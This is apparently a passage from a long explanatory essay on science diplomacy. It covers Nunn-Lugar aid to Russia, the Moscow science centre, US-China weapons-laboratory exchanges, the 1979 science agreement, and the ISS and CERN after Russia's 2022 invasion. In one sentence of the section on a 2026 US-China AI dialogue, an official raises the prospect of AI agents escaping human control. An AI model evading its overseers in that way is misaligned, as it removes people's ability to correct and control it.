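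Other evidence also points to a slowdown. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) described the work as gaining momentum after a slow start, but its *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) was subtitled "Limited Progress". The Energy Department had created a new office in 1999 to run the programme and had moved responsibility for countries other than Russia elsewhere.

The explanation is harder to test. Much of it depends on 2002 interviews with laboratory staff and officials, many of them anonymous. Some people in the laboratories and the lower ranks of the Energy Department refused to talk because they feared trouble for criticising the programme. Their fear is some evidence of tight control from headquarters, but laboratory scientists would naturally prefer a system that gave them more authority. The remaining sites may also have been harder to enter. As early as 1995, Russia told the Energy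 Department that it might never allow Americans into a few highly sensitive places. A 1993 Russian law made security arrangements at nuclear weapons sites a state secret, and Russia's security service became more involved as the decade went on.

Officials also had good reason to want control. The United States was sending expensive equipment to organisations that still made weapons, and Congress wanted to know what happened to it. American negotiators had won the right to inspect the aid, but by October 1994 the Pentagon had not carried out any audits. Russia and Ukraine objected to the procedures, and settling their objections took months. The Pentagon completed its first audit in Belarus in January 1995 and its first in Russia, of the railcar kits, that May. It then gave Congress a required report on the use of the aid almost five months late.

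GAO had also found that in 1994 the programme had no long-term plan and no estimate of the total cost of meeting its aims. Officials expected to keep asking for $400 million a year because they believed Congress considered the amount acceptable. Scientists who knew the security at Sarov in detail could not have decided how much to spend on eliminating Ukrainian missiles or Russian nerve gas. The Pentagon later began writing annual plans but missed the 1996 deadline, partly because a budget crisis in 1995 had sent some of its staff home.

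For nuclear material, the State Department favoured a compromise. One of its officials told GAO that the government had agreed in principle to be flexible about inspections because preventing theft was so urgent. Most of the equipment was specialised and permanently installed, so the Russians could not easily use it for anything else. Strict inspection is more useful for aid such as cranes or grants, which can serve many purposes.

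### How the science centre opened

The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to give weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would not sell their knowledge abroad. By Russian estimates, several hundred people could design a nuclear weapon and another 10,000 had related skills.

The Russian parliament held up the agreement for almost two years. In 1992, two American officials each spent about 11 weeks in Moscow on temporary assignment to the centre, which could not yet open. In December 1993, after Yeltsin had dissolved the parliament, the four founders signed a protocol to apply the agreement provisionally, which meant carrying it out before it formally came into force. This allowed the centre to open on 3 March 1994. Provisional application gave the centre a legal basis quickly, but a weaker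 one than ratification would have, because a government can usually end it by telling the other parties that it does not intend to join the treaty.

The centre funded projects quickly once it opened, committing about $30 million to 54 projects by the end of its second board meeting in June 1994. A year later it had approved 130 projects, worth $60 million and involving 8,200 scientists and engineers. The United States was providing about $25 million of this, so other funders were paying for more than half. Their share would have helped if Congress had cut the US contribution, but it did not protect the centre against a decision by Russia, where it had its headquarters.

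The centre paid scientists directly every three months, which made it harder for their institutes to take the money. Each institute received its own payment, of up to 10%, only after its scientists had successfully finished the project. Pentagon auditors examined the centre's accounts in March 1995 and found them fair.

### Did the centre pay people who still made weapons?

Programme documents often described the recipients as "former" weapons scientists. GAO found in 1995 that many had kept their jobs at institutes that did weapons work. Some spent as little as 10% of their time on the centre's projects and could have spent the rest on Russian weapons. The centre recorded only the hours it paid for. It was also short of staff and could not visit projects every three months as it wanted.

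Centre officials doubted that most recipients were doing other work. They said scientists stayed formally employed by their institutes to keep social benefits that the centre did not offer. The State Department said the programme was meant to pay active weapons scientists, because other countries would want to hire them. The centre banned the use of its money for weapons, but nobody had promised that recipients would stop working on Russia's own weapons.

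That reply is consistent with the centre's purpose. Russia already had nuclear weapons, and a physicist who stayed in Sarov was less dangerous to the United States than one who moved to Iran or North Korea. But the grants may have helped Russia's weapons institutes indirectly, by helping them keep staff they could not afford to pay properly. Some projects were also close to weapons work. After a review of possible military uses, the centre paid, with American support, to develop a commercial streak camera, a very fast camera that can also be useful in nuclear testing.

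The number of scientists the centre kept in Russia is hard to estimate. State Department officials told GAO that the experts seemed to be staying, but the officials could not tell how much the grants contributed. By 1995 the centre had reached at least 1,000 of an estimated 3,000 core specialists. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) found that the State Department still lacked complete information on the number and location of senior scientists. Russia had not granted the department access to those at important defence ministry institutes, so the centre may have had little contact with some of the people it most wanted to reach.

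### Russia's withdrawal and the move to Kazakhstan

Under its 1995 plan, the State Department expected to reduce the American contribution to the centre to almost nothing by 2003, when companies and other agencies would take over the funding. Russia's economy recovered before the plan had succeeded. A senior Russian atomic energy official later told GAO, which was reviewing a similar Energy Department programme, that Russia had a strong economy and its scientists were no longer a risk.

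In 2010 Russia planned its withdrawal from the centre. The Moscow office did not announce its closure until July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, PONARS Eurasia reported. The long notice presumably gave scientists time to finish projects. The centre could continue without Russia because it belonged to several governments. It had also paid for work in Kazakhstan since its early years. But the move could not make up for the loss of Russia, which had most of the weapons scientists the centre was founded to employ.

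### The umbrella agreement and its substitute

In June 2013 Russia told the United States that it would not renew the Nunn–Lugar umbrella agreement, which provided the legal framework for American projects in Russia. The two governments signed a protocol that placed the projects under an existing treaty, the 2003 Framework Agreement on a Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation, so they did not need to negotiate a new umbrella agreement.

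The substitute saved only part of the programme. Russia's defence ministry stopped taking part, while the US Energy Department and Rosatom kept some projects going, according to Roll Call. These projects improved security at sites with nuclear material and lasted about 18 months, until Russia ended them in December 2014 during the crisis over Ukraine. The 2003 agreement could provide legal terms for the work, but the Americans still needed Rosatom's permission to enter the sites.

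The Energy Department asked for $92.3 million for threat reduction work in Russia in the 2015 financial year, and Congress gave it nothing. A defence law also ended Nunn–Lugar cooperation with Russia after that year unless Congress passed a new law to allow it. Congress did not take back money it had approved earlier, so the department could in theory have used that to restart work. By then American officials were worried about equipment they could no longer visit. Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department said somebody had to maintain the fences and keep the video cameras working.

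## US–China nuclear laboratory exchanges and the 1979 science agreement

American weapons scientists began a joint programme with China in the mid-1990s, while they were also helping Russia guard its plutonium. The Chinese programme was far smaller than the Russian one and stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets. The general science agreement the two governments signed in 1979 outlasted that dispute and several later ones. It is still in force but covers much less than it used to.

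### From private visits to an official programme

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of the exchanges. As director of Los Alamos, Hecker wanted more cooperation than Washington allowed, so he is not a neutral source.

The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who visited Los Alamos in 1978. He later arranged for the laboratory's former director, Harold Agnew, to tour Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, which no Westerner had seen. Agnew brought home rocks for Los Alamos to analyse. He also passed on a Chinese request for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

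Each side used these visits to learn about the other's weapons. At a Washington dinner in 1979, Agnew met a Chinese physicist without knowing that the physicist had led experimental work on China's bomb. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked in foreign intelligence analysis.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He found primitive facilities and candid scientists who were keen to do basic research with Los Alamos. He did not know that the academy was testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week. According to a later history by the researcher Hui Zhang, the test helped China develop more advanced warheads.

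In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories on arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Prindle (1998), who managed the China programmes at Sandia, writes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that the programme's legal basis was a series of letters between the departments and the laboratory directors. Sandia took part with Los Alamos and Livermore.

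Each country paid its own costs. At its peak, American funding for the programme supported the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three laboratories.

Hecker had wanted to start with basic science, as the laboratories had in Russia, but the State Department limited the programme to arms control and nuclear security. A group of officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it. The Energy Department also brought in more of its laboratories, and the Chinese added civilian institutes. Hecker thought Los Alamos had lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons researchers because of these changes.

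### What the scientists did together

The scientists held their first workshops in 1996. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, the Americans explained how weapons scientists help the US government decide which nuclear goods should not be exported. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, and a representative of the academy said that its experts knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us".

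The Chinese also turned down proposals, including one from American scientists to jointly analyse seismic signals from mines so that monitors of the nuclear test ban would not mistake mining for a test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might help outsiders work out the yields of past explosions, and the academy declined because it did not consider seismic work part of its job.

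The largest project was a demonstration in mid-1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute near Beijing. It showed Chinese officials how to guard and keep track of nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

### The Cox Report and the Wen Ho Lee case

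In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a classified Chinese document that referred to the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles.

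The Cox Committee concluded in its *Cox Report* (1999) that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. In the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, it blamed espionage, the study of unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the weapons laboratories. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the findings unanimously, according to the report's introduction.

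In March 1999 The New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors later charged him with moving restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but not with passing it to China. A judge held him in solitary confinement, then released him with an apology after he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information. The newspaper admitted that it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker defends the exchanges but calls Lee's security violations egregious.

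The Chinese side ended the programme. In February 1999, after the White House had released some of the committee's conclusions, Chinese agencies told the American organisers that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. They postponed visits and then cancelled other activities. In Washington, officials and members of Congress strongly discouraged further contact. No treaty governed the programme, so withholding permission for scientists to meet was enough to stop it.

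### The security case and the scientists' reply

The best evidence for stopping the exchanges came from a panel chaired by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up some of its work by showing designers which approaches to focus on. An unclassified conversation can be more useful to someone who already knows part of the answer. A separate panel under former senator Warren Rudman criticised the Energy Department for resisting security measures.

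The Cox Committee also complained, in a passage reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their objectives and that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits. The 1994 test lends some support to the first complaint, although weapons scientists anywhere would be unlikely to tell foreign guests about a test.

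Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, replied that the committee had given no evidence of a leak through the exchanges. They also described the precautions:

- Chinese visitors to Livermore stayed out of classified areas, apart from the director's office, which they entered for reasons of protocol.
- Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, and briefed American travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards.
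- American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and made their own hotel arrangements.
- The US embassy in Beijing had to approve every visit to China.

Marco Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, wrote the chapter on the exchanges, and the volume's editor was a former Livermore director. Both had reason to defend the laboratories. But the dates support them on the W-88. The informant produced his document in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996, so the official programme was almost certainly not the source of that information, though someone could have let it slip during the looser visits of the 1980s.

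The Jeremiah panel could not determine how much China had learned from spying, scientific contacts, publications or its own research. It thought Chinese designers had probably used American information to guide their own designs rather than to copy American warheads. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratories' foreign contacts, which it noted might be valuable for nuclear safety. Hecker complains that the US government ignored this advice.

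He adds that Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised weapons research. He says this to answer the charge of theft, but critics of the exchanges could also use it, since security officers cannot stop a visitor from noticing how a good laboratory works. The academy later built research facilities much like those at the American laboratories, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing. But most of that progress came after 1999, and the academy kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories. Ending the exchanges did not prevent the progress, and the Americans lost one of their few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

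### The attempts to restart

Relations had improved by late 2003, and Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker that he was in favour but that the letter had not said the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons development, wanted the Americans to state this.

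Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal" but not to "beneficial". He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it. Hu explained that Qian would not, because the wording was a matter of personal honour to him. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Committee's accusations and had begun to sneer at the scientists they had previously credited with building the country's bombs and missiles.

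Barack Obama endorsed new laboratory exchanges in 2008, but his administration did not supply the wording either. In 2014 Hui Zhang called for the exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The exchanges had not resumed as of July 2026.

Civilian work recovered much sooner. The institute that had hosted the 1998 demonstration held another with the American laboratories in May 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. They also cooperated on a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes the academy learned better practices from its civilian colleagues, but he concedes that the Americans cannot be sure how much, because they had lost direct contact with the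 academy.

After moving to Stanford University, Hecker organised workshops on nuclear terrorism and North Korea with some of the academy's scientists. Charitable foundations paid for the workshops, and the last took place in 2022. The participants could discuss many of the original subjects because neither government had to call the meetings official cooperation.

### How the science agreement works

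Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It sets general terms under which agencies of the two governments can arrange joint work. It has no budget, so the agencies pay for the work themselves. The agencies have signed nearly 100 protocols this way, according to *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* (Zhang, 2024).

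The agreement also encourages cooperation between universities and other laboratories. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits it with advances in health, environmental technology and palaeontology. Some of this research might have happened anyway, but official approval makes it easier for a cautious institution to accept a foreign partner.

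The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years, most recently in 2018, under Trump. When that term ended in August 2023, the Biden administration agreed only to a six-month extension while it negotiated new terms. It agreed to another in February 2024, as Han and Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

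On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol in Beijing that renewed the 1979 science agreement for five years. They backdated the new term to 27 August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), so there was formally no gap. The agreement should last until August 2029.

### What the 2024 renewal left out

The renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies, according to *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among the excluded technologies. The subjects it lists as remaining include climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality.

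According to The Washington Times (2024), the State Department said the new terms strengthened intellectual property protections and added provisions on transparency and "data reciprocity". Reciprocity presumably means that American agencies that share data can expect comparable data in return. The agreement also now has rules to protect researchers' safety. Some critics had complained that the old version ignored China's restrictive and potentially risky conditions for foreign researchers.

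Despite these changes, some Republicans in Congress argued that Biden should have left the decision to President-elect Trump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Others complained more generally about Chinese hacking and theft of technology. A specialist in Chinese intellectual property law answered in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) that the agreement had probably benefited China more in the past, but that the United States could now gain from working with a country that leads in several fields.

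*Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China's investigation of the Energy Department's research ties with China, argues that Chinese institutions put the state's military and economic goals above scientific openness. This argument may be a more serious threat to the agreement. If it is right, excluding AI and quantum computing does not solve the problem, because a geology institute answers to the same state. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s were also limited to a narrow list of approved topics, but the limits did not save them, because the Cox Committee objected to contact with Chinese weapons scientists in general.

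The science agreement has been easier to defend because most of its participants have nothing to do with weapons. It also covers so many agencies that a scandal in one project does not have to end the others.

It is unclear how much the two governments have used the agreement since the renewal. If agencies stop proposing projects, it could fall out of use while staying in force, as the US–Russian research agreement of 2013 did.

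### The AI dialogue of 2026

Because the renewed science agreement excludes AI, the two governments needed a separate arrangement to discuss it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and hold its next exchange by November. The two countries would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents, to help keep serious ones from escalating.

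The Americans call the AI dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted Beijing as replying that it "respects the US side's wording". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese spokesman was still calling it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" three days after the announcement. In the 2000s a disagreement over one word helped keep the weapons laboratories apart for years, but this time each government used its own name.

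The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the risk of terrorists or criminals acquiring cyber or biological weapons. Both governments have reason to worry about these dangers, much as both wanted to keep nuclear material from thieves. However, the announcements promised only talks and a channel, not joint testing or research.

The US–China communication channel for AI incidents had no start date, and the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026, in Greek). These details matter because a company or agency may not want to tell a rival country that it has lost control of a model, especially if doing so would reveal what the model can do.

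The dialogue was also part of a wider deal that included tariff cuts and a trade truce. The two sides extended the truce by only two months beyond 10 November. It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

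## The International Space Station and CERN after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 led American and Russian nuclear weapons scientists to stop meeting, but the two countries kept running the International Space Station together. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, governments again had to decide which scientific partnerships with Russia to keep. The station partnership survived and is due to last until 2030. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, cut its ties with Russian institutes in November 2024. Europe also gave up a Mars mission it had been about to launch with Russia.

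Eleven European countries signed the space station agreement, and all eleven are members of CERN. Their opinion of the invasion therefore cannot explain why they kept working with Russia on the station but ended their partnership with it at CERN.

### How the two halves of the station depend on each other

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European Space Agency (ESA) share the International Space Station. It has a Russian segment and an American one, which includes the European and Japanese modules.

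The station orbits at a height of about 400 kilometres, where traces of air slow it down, and it would gradually sink if engines did not push it back up. In 2022 it relied on Russia for this. According to a NASA document quoted by Futurism, the Russian segment "provides all of the propulsion" for raising the orbit, controlling which way the station points, avoiding debris and eventually bringing it down. Some of that propulsion comes from visiting Russian Progress cargo ships, according to Universe Today's *Wondering how Dependant ISS is on Russia?* The American segment supplies electricity and life support. Each side trains its crew to respond fully only to failures in its own segment, so at least one American and one Russian must always be aboard.

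NASA was testing an American cargo ship, Cygnus, as a partial substitute for the Russian system. According to NASA's answers, reprinted by SciTechDaily, Cygnus could give the station small boosts, but it could not carry enough propellant for the long term, and the station still needed the Russian segment to keep it pointing the right way. Replacing the Russian system would have taken new hardware and software and a lot of money and time. NASA wanted to keep the partnership, so it had reason to stress these difficulties, but Russian engineers had a similar problem with electricity.

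### The treaty and its exit clause

The space station partners signed an intergovernmental agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. In 1985, during an earlier phase of planning, they had relied on memoranda between their space agencies. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* explains that they later wanted explicit backing from governments, partly because each party would have to commit billions of dollars over many years. The agreement took effect for the United States and Russia in March 2001, and for most of the European countries only in 2005. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists no ratification by Britain.

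The formal process for leaving is fairly easy. Under Article 28, reproduced by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, any partner state may withdraw at any time by giving at least one year's written notice. The partners must then try to agree on the terms of its departure. If Russia had given notice on the day of the invasion, it could have left by the end of February 2023. The article covers only partners that choose to leave, so governments that wanted Russia out could not use it to remove Russia.

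### Threats and seat exchanges in 2022

In the weeks after the invasion, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, hinted that Russia might end its cooperation in space. Universe Today reported that the state news agency RIA Novosti had posted a video showing the Russian modules detaching from the station. NASA responded by publishing answers to common questions about the station. Russia would have had trouble carrying out the threat because its modules could not simply detach and operate on their own.

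In July 2022 Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. That same month, Roscosmos and NASA signed an agreement under which each agency flies members of the other's crew on its own spacecraft, the Russian Soyuz or the American Crew Dragon, without charge. If an accident grounds one type of spacecraft, the other can still deliver someone to run each segment of the station.

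NASA had previously bought seats on Soyuz because it had no crewed spacecraft between the space shuttle's last flight in 2011 and the first Crew Dragon missions in 2020. The seat exchange gave NASA a backup without sending money to Russia during the war. *NASA works to maintain Russian cooperation in space* noted in 2022 that without Soyuz, NASA would have only one spacecraft for its crews until Boeing's Starliner was ready. Starliner still lacked the necessary certification in August 2026.

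Russia did not leave the station after Borisov's announcement. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the Russian segment, said in an interview published by Roscosmos that Russia had to stay until its own planned station was operating, according to BusinessWorld. In 2023 the Russian government approved operations until 2028.

### How long the partners will stay

President Biden announced in 2021 that the United States would operate the station until 2030, and Congress put the date into law the next year. Europe and Japan agreed to it in 2022 and Canada in 2023. Russia agreed in July 2026, when Dmitry Bakanov, by then the head of Roscosmos, met NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. NASA issued no statement but confirmed Bakanov's account, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*.

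Russia and the United States have worked out a joint programme to wind down International Space Station flights in late 2030, according to a Russian deputy prime minister's office quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Bakanov had said the two countries would begin bringing the station down after 2028. NASA had hoped to settle the matter sooner. Its inspector general found that the agency had expected Roscosmos to commit in summer 2023 to the plan for bringing the station down, according to Interfax's *NASA, Roscosmos yet to approve deorbit plan for ISS*.

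Accounts differ on how long the seat exchange has been extended. Bakanov said the partners had extended it to 2030 at the Americans' request, and Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* described this as the fourth extension. But the Russian news site Gazeta.ru reported that Dana Weigel, who is responsible for NASA's programmes in low Earth orbit, told reporters in August 2026 that NASA aimed to renew the exchange for a year or 18 months at a time. The two agencies probably intend to continue it until 2030 through a series of shorter agreements.

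### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and signed a cooperation agreement in 1993. Another agreement replaced it in 2019 and ran until 30 November 2024.

The CERN Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. CERN and Russian scientists stopped sitting on committees at each other's institutions. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* quotes a description of the measures as an "effective suspension of all exchanges of funds, materials and personnel". However, hundreds of scientists from Russian institutions kept their access to CERN for another two and a half years.

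In June 2022 the CERN Council declared that it intended to end the agreements with Russia and its ally Belarus when they expired. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, said this left "the door ajar" for cooperation if conditions allowed, Courthouse News reported. In spring 2023 the teams running CERN's experiments decided to leave Russian institutes' names out of their papers' author lists, according to Physics Today (2024).

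The CERN Council confirmed its decision to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus in December 2023. It had to act because, according to CERN, the agreements renew automatically for another five years unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

About 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access to CERN, according to Chemistry World. The rule depended on a scientist's employer rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist at a German university could continue. CERN also lost money and equipment, which is harder to measure. Russian institutes had helped build and run the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and had promised parts for its upgrade. CERN and its remaining partners had to replace those contributions or manage without them, but the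 accelerator kept running.

### Was CERN right to do it?

European governments founded CERN after the Second World War to bring nations together through peaceful science. According to a CERN statement, the member states argued in 2022 that one country's aggression against another went against that purpose. Moscow criticised the break. A defender of cooperation could argue that contact between scientists is most useful when governments are enemies, and that CERN worked with Soviet scientists during the Cold War, even after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

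The break also punished people who had no say in the war, and physicists in Russia take a serious risk if they publicly criticise the war. But most of their institutes belong to the Russian state, so continued joint work would have lent CERN's prestige to the government that ordered the invasion. The Council's decision makes more sense as a refusal to treat the relationship as normal than as an attempt to change Russia's conduct in Ukraine, which it was never likely to do. The long delay before the break gave students and research teams time to finish or hand over their work.

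The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. Physics Today called the institute "the focus of both hope and controversy". Founded in 1956, it is an intergovernmental organisation with its own agreement with CERN. It had 15 member states in March 2026, according to 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие*. Cutting it off would have penalised other countries along with Russia, and keeping it made it easier to resume cooperation with Russia later.

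The controversy is understandable because Russia hosts the institute and was by far its largest funder. One of the institute's scientists also told 360.ru that its new accelerator complex irradiates electronic parts to test whether they will work reliably in spacecraft. The same tests could help designers of military satellites. The exception was still in place when CERN's agreement with Russia ended in 2024, but it is unclear how much CERN and Dubna have worked together since.

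### The Mars rover that lost its lander

ESA and Roscosmos had planned to launch ExoMars, a mission to search for signs of past life on Mars, in September 2022. Europe had built the rover, named Rosalind Franklin, and Russia was to provide the rocket and the landing platform. ESA suspended the project in March 2022 and ended its cooperation with Roscosmos on the mission that July. ESA then moved the launch to 2028, and European companies took over the lander. In 2024 NASA agreed to arrange the launch and supply braking engines and the small radioactive heaters that keep the rover warm.

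### Did mutual dependence save the station?

Dependence seems to explain why the Americans and Russians both stayed in the space station partnership while CERN removed Russian institutes. Neither side could run the station alone in 2022, whereas CERN could run its accelerator without those institutes.

Mutual dependence explains ExoMars less well. Europe depended on Russia for both the rocket and the lander, but ESA still ended the partnership. One likely reason is that Russia needed Europe much less than Europe needed Russia. Another is that the rover could wait in storage, whereas the station constantly needs fuel, power and repairs and would be in trouble within months if a partner stopped supplying them. With only three cases, it is impossible to tell whether the station partnership survived because the dependence was mutual or because it was urgent.

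The partners may also have kept cooperating for safety reasons. No government wanted to be responsible for deaths in orbit, which surely encouraged restraint in the first weeks of the war. But crews always have a spacecraft docked to take them home, so the partners could have agreed on an orderly evacuation. Instead they signed the seat exchange and kept sending people up. The danger to people on the ground is harder to avoid. Bringing the 420-tonne station down safely over empty ocean requires engines, and in 2022 those were Russian, so this explanation also depends on Russian propulsion.

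The space station treaty probably mattered less. Russia could have left it at any time with a year's notice, whereas its agreement with CERN was designed to run for five years. If legal terms had decided the outcome, the station partnership would have been more likely to break down than the one with CERN. The treaty did make it easier to stay, because the partners already had rules and did not need to negotiate new ones during the war.

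The difficulty of replacing the partnership explains more, especially after 2022. Without the partnership, NASA would have needed a new propulsion system, and Russia would have had nowhere to send its cosmonauts. Russia's space programme has been short of money for years, and the first module of its new station is not due until 2028. In April 2026 Bakanov stressed the importance of matching the end of the old station to the start of the new one, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*. A country that stays until it has a replacement is acting on the difficulty of leaving. That difficulty is one measure of dependence, so this explanation is more a refinement of the dependence explanation than a rival to it.

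CERN also had the advantage of a fixed end date, which let it end the partnership without breaking an agreement and gave it more than two years to prepare. But Russia's commitment to the station had an end date as well. In 2022 Russia had not formally agreed to stay beyond 2024, and it could have let its participation run out then or in 2028, but it extended both times. CERN's partnership, by contrast, would have renewed automatically if CERN had not sent notice. The fixed date made the break more orderly, but the Council still had to decide to make it.

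The years after 2030 will better show how much the cooperation depends on the two countries needing each other to stay in orbit. Bakanov says they will continue to exchange crews and technical data once they have separate stations. If they do, habit, prestige or scientific interest must have played a larger part than events since 2022 suggest.

### What dependence has cost NASA

The American government had good reason to break with Russia in 2022 and imposed economic sanctions, but it could not end cooperation on the space station. In July 2026, with the war still going on, Isaacman became the first NASA administrator since 2018 to attend a launch at Baikonur. The visit helped secure the station's last years, but it also gave Russia a public display of normal relations with the United States.

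The war has also threatened equipment that NASA relies on. In August 2026 Ukrainian missiles damaged the factory in Samara that assembles Soyuz rockets (Lapointe, 2026, *Ukraine Strikes Rocket Factory Critical to Russia's Space Program*). The rockets carry both American astronauts and Russian military satellites. Ukraine had a legitimate reason to attack the factory, but a long interruption in production could leave NASA without its backup for Crew Dragon and the station short of Progress cargo ships. Russia's launches were vulnerable even without the war. In November 2025 a service platform at Baikonur collapsed, delaying several flights.

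NASA's worst problem has been an air leak in a small chamber between the Russian Zvezda module and the port where Progress ships dock. Crews first noticed the leak in September 2019 and had found at least six cracks by the end of 2021. In June 2024 NASA rated the leak five out of five for both likelihood and severity, SpaceNews reported. The Russians control the module and disagree with NASA about how serious the leak is. NASA can close the hatch between the American and Russian segments when the chamber is open, but it cannot repair the leak itself.

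On 5 June 2026, after new leaks appeared, Roscosmos decided to attempt a more extensive repair. NASA ordered five of the seven people aboard to shelter in a docked Crew Dragon, according to *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter*. One of the five was Andrey Fedyaev, a Russian who had flown up on that spacecraft under the seat exchange. About two hours later Roscosmos postponed the repair, and the crew went back to work. The cosmonauts later applied more sealant instead, but it did not solve the problem.

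The two sides' accounts of what happened next differ. In October Georgy Trishkin, who analyses rocket launches, wrote on his Telegram channel that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing the chamber. He cited unnamed sources, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site. Bakanov denied on 29 October that anyone was mothballing it, and his deputy said it still worked for refuelling and for raising the station's orbit, Kommersant reported. Zak wrote in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* that the partners had decided to keep it permanently closed. These accounts may describe the same arrangement, since the deputy also said the air pressure inside was 200–250 millimetres of mercury, about a quarter to a third of normal, so crew members could not simply go in and unload cargo.

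According to Zak, a Progress ship would from then on dock first at another Russian module, where the crew could unload it. It would then move to the leaking chamber's port, with the hatches shut, because that is the best place from which to raise the station's orbit. NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life, which will reduce NASA's need for Russian engines in the final descent. Until then, NASA depends on Progress ships docking at the station's leaking end.

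## Terms that help a partnership survive, and the case against them

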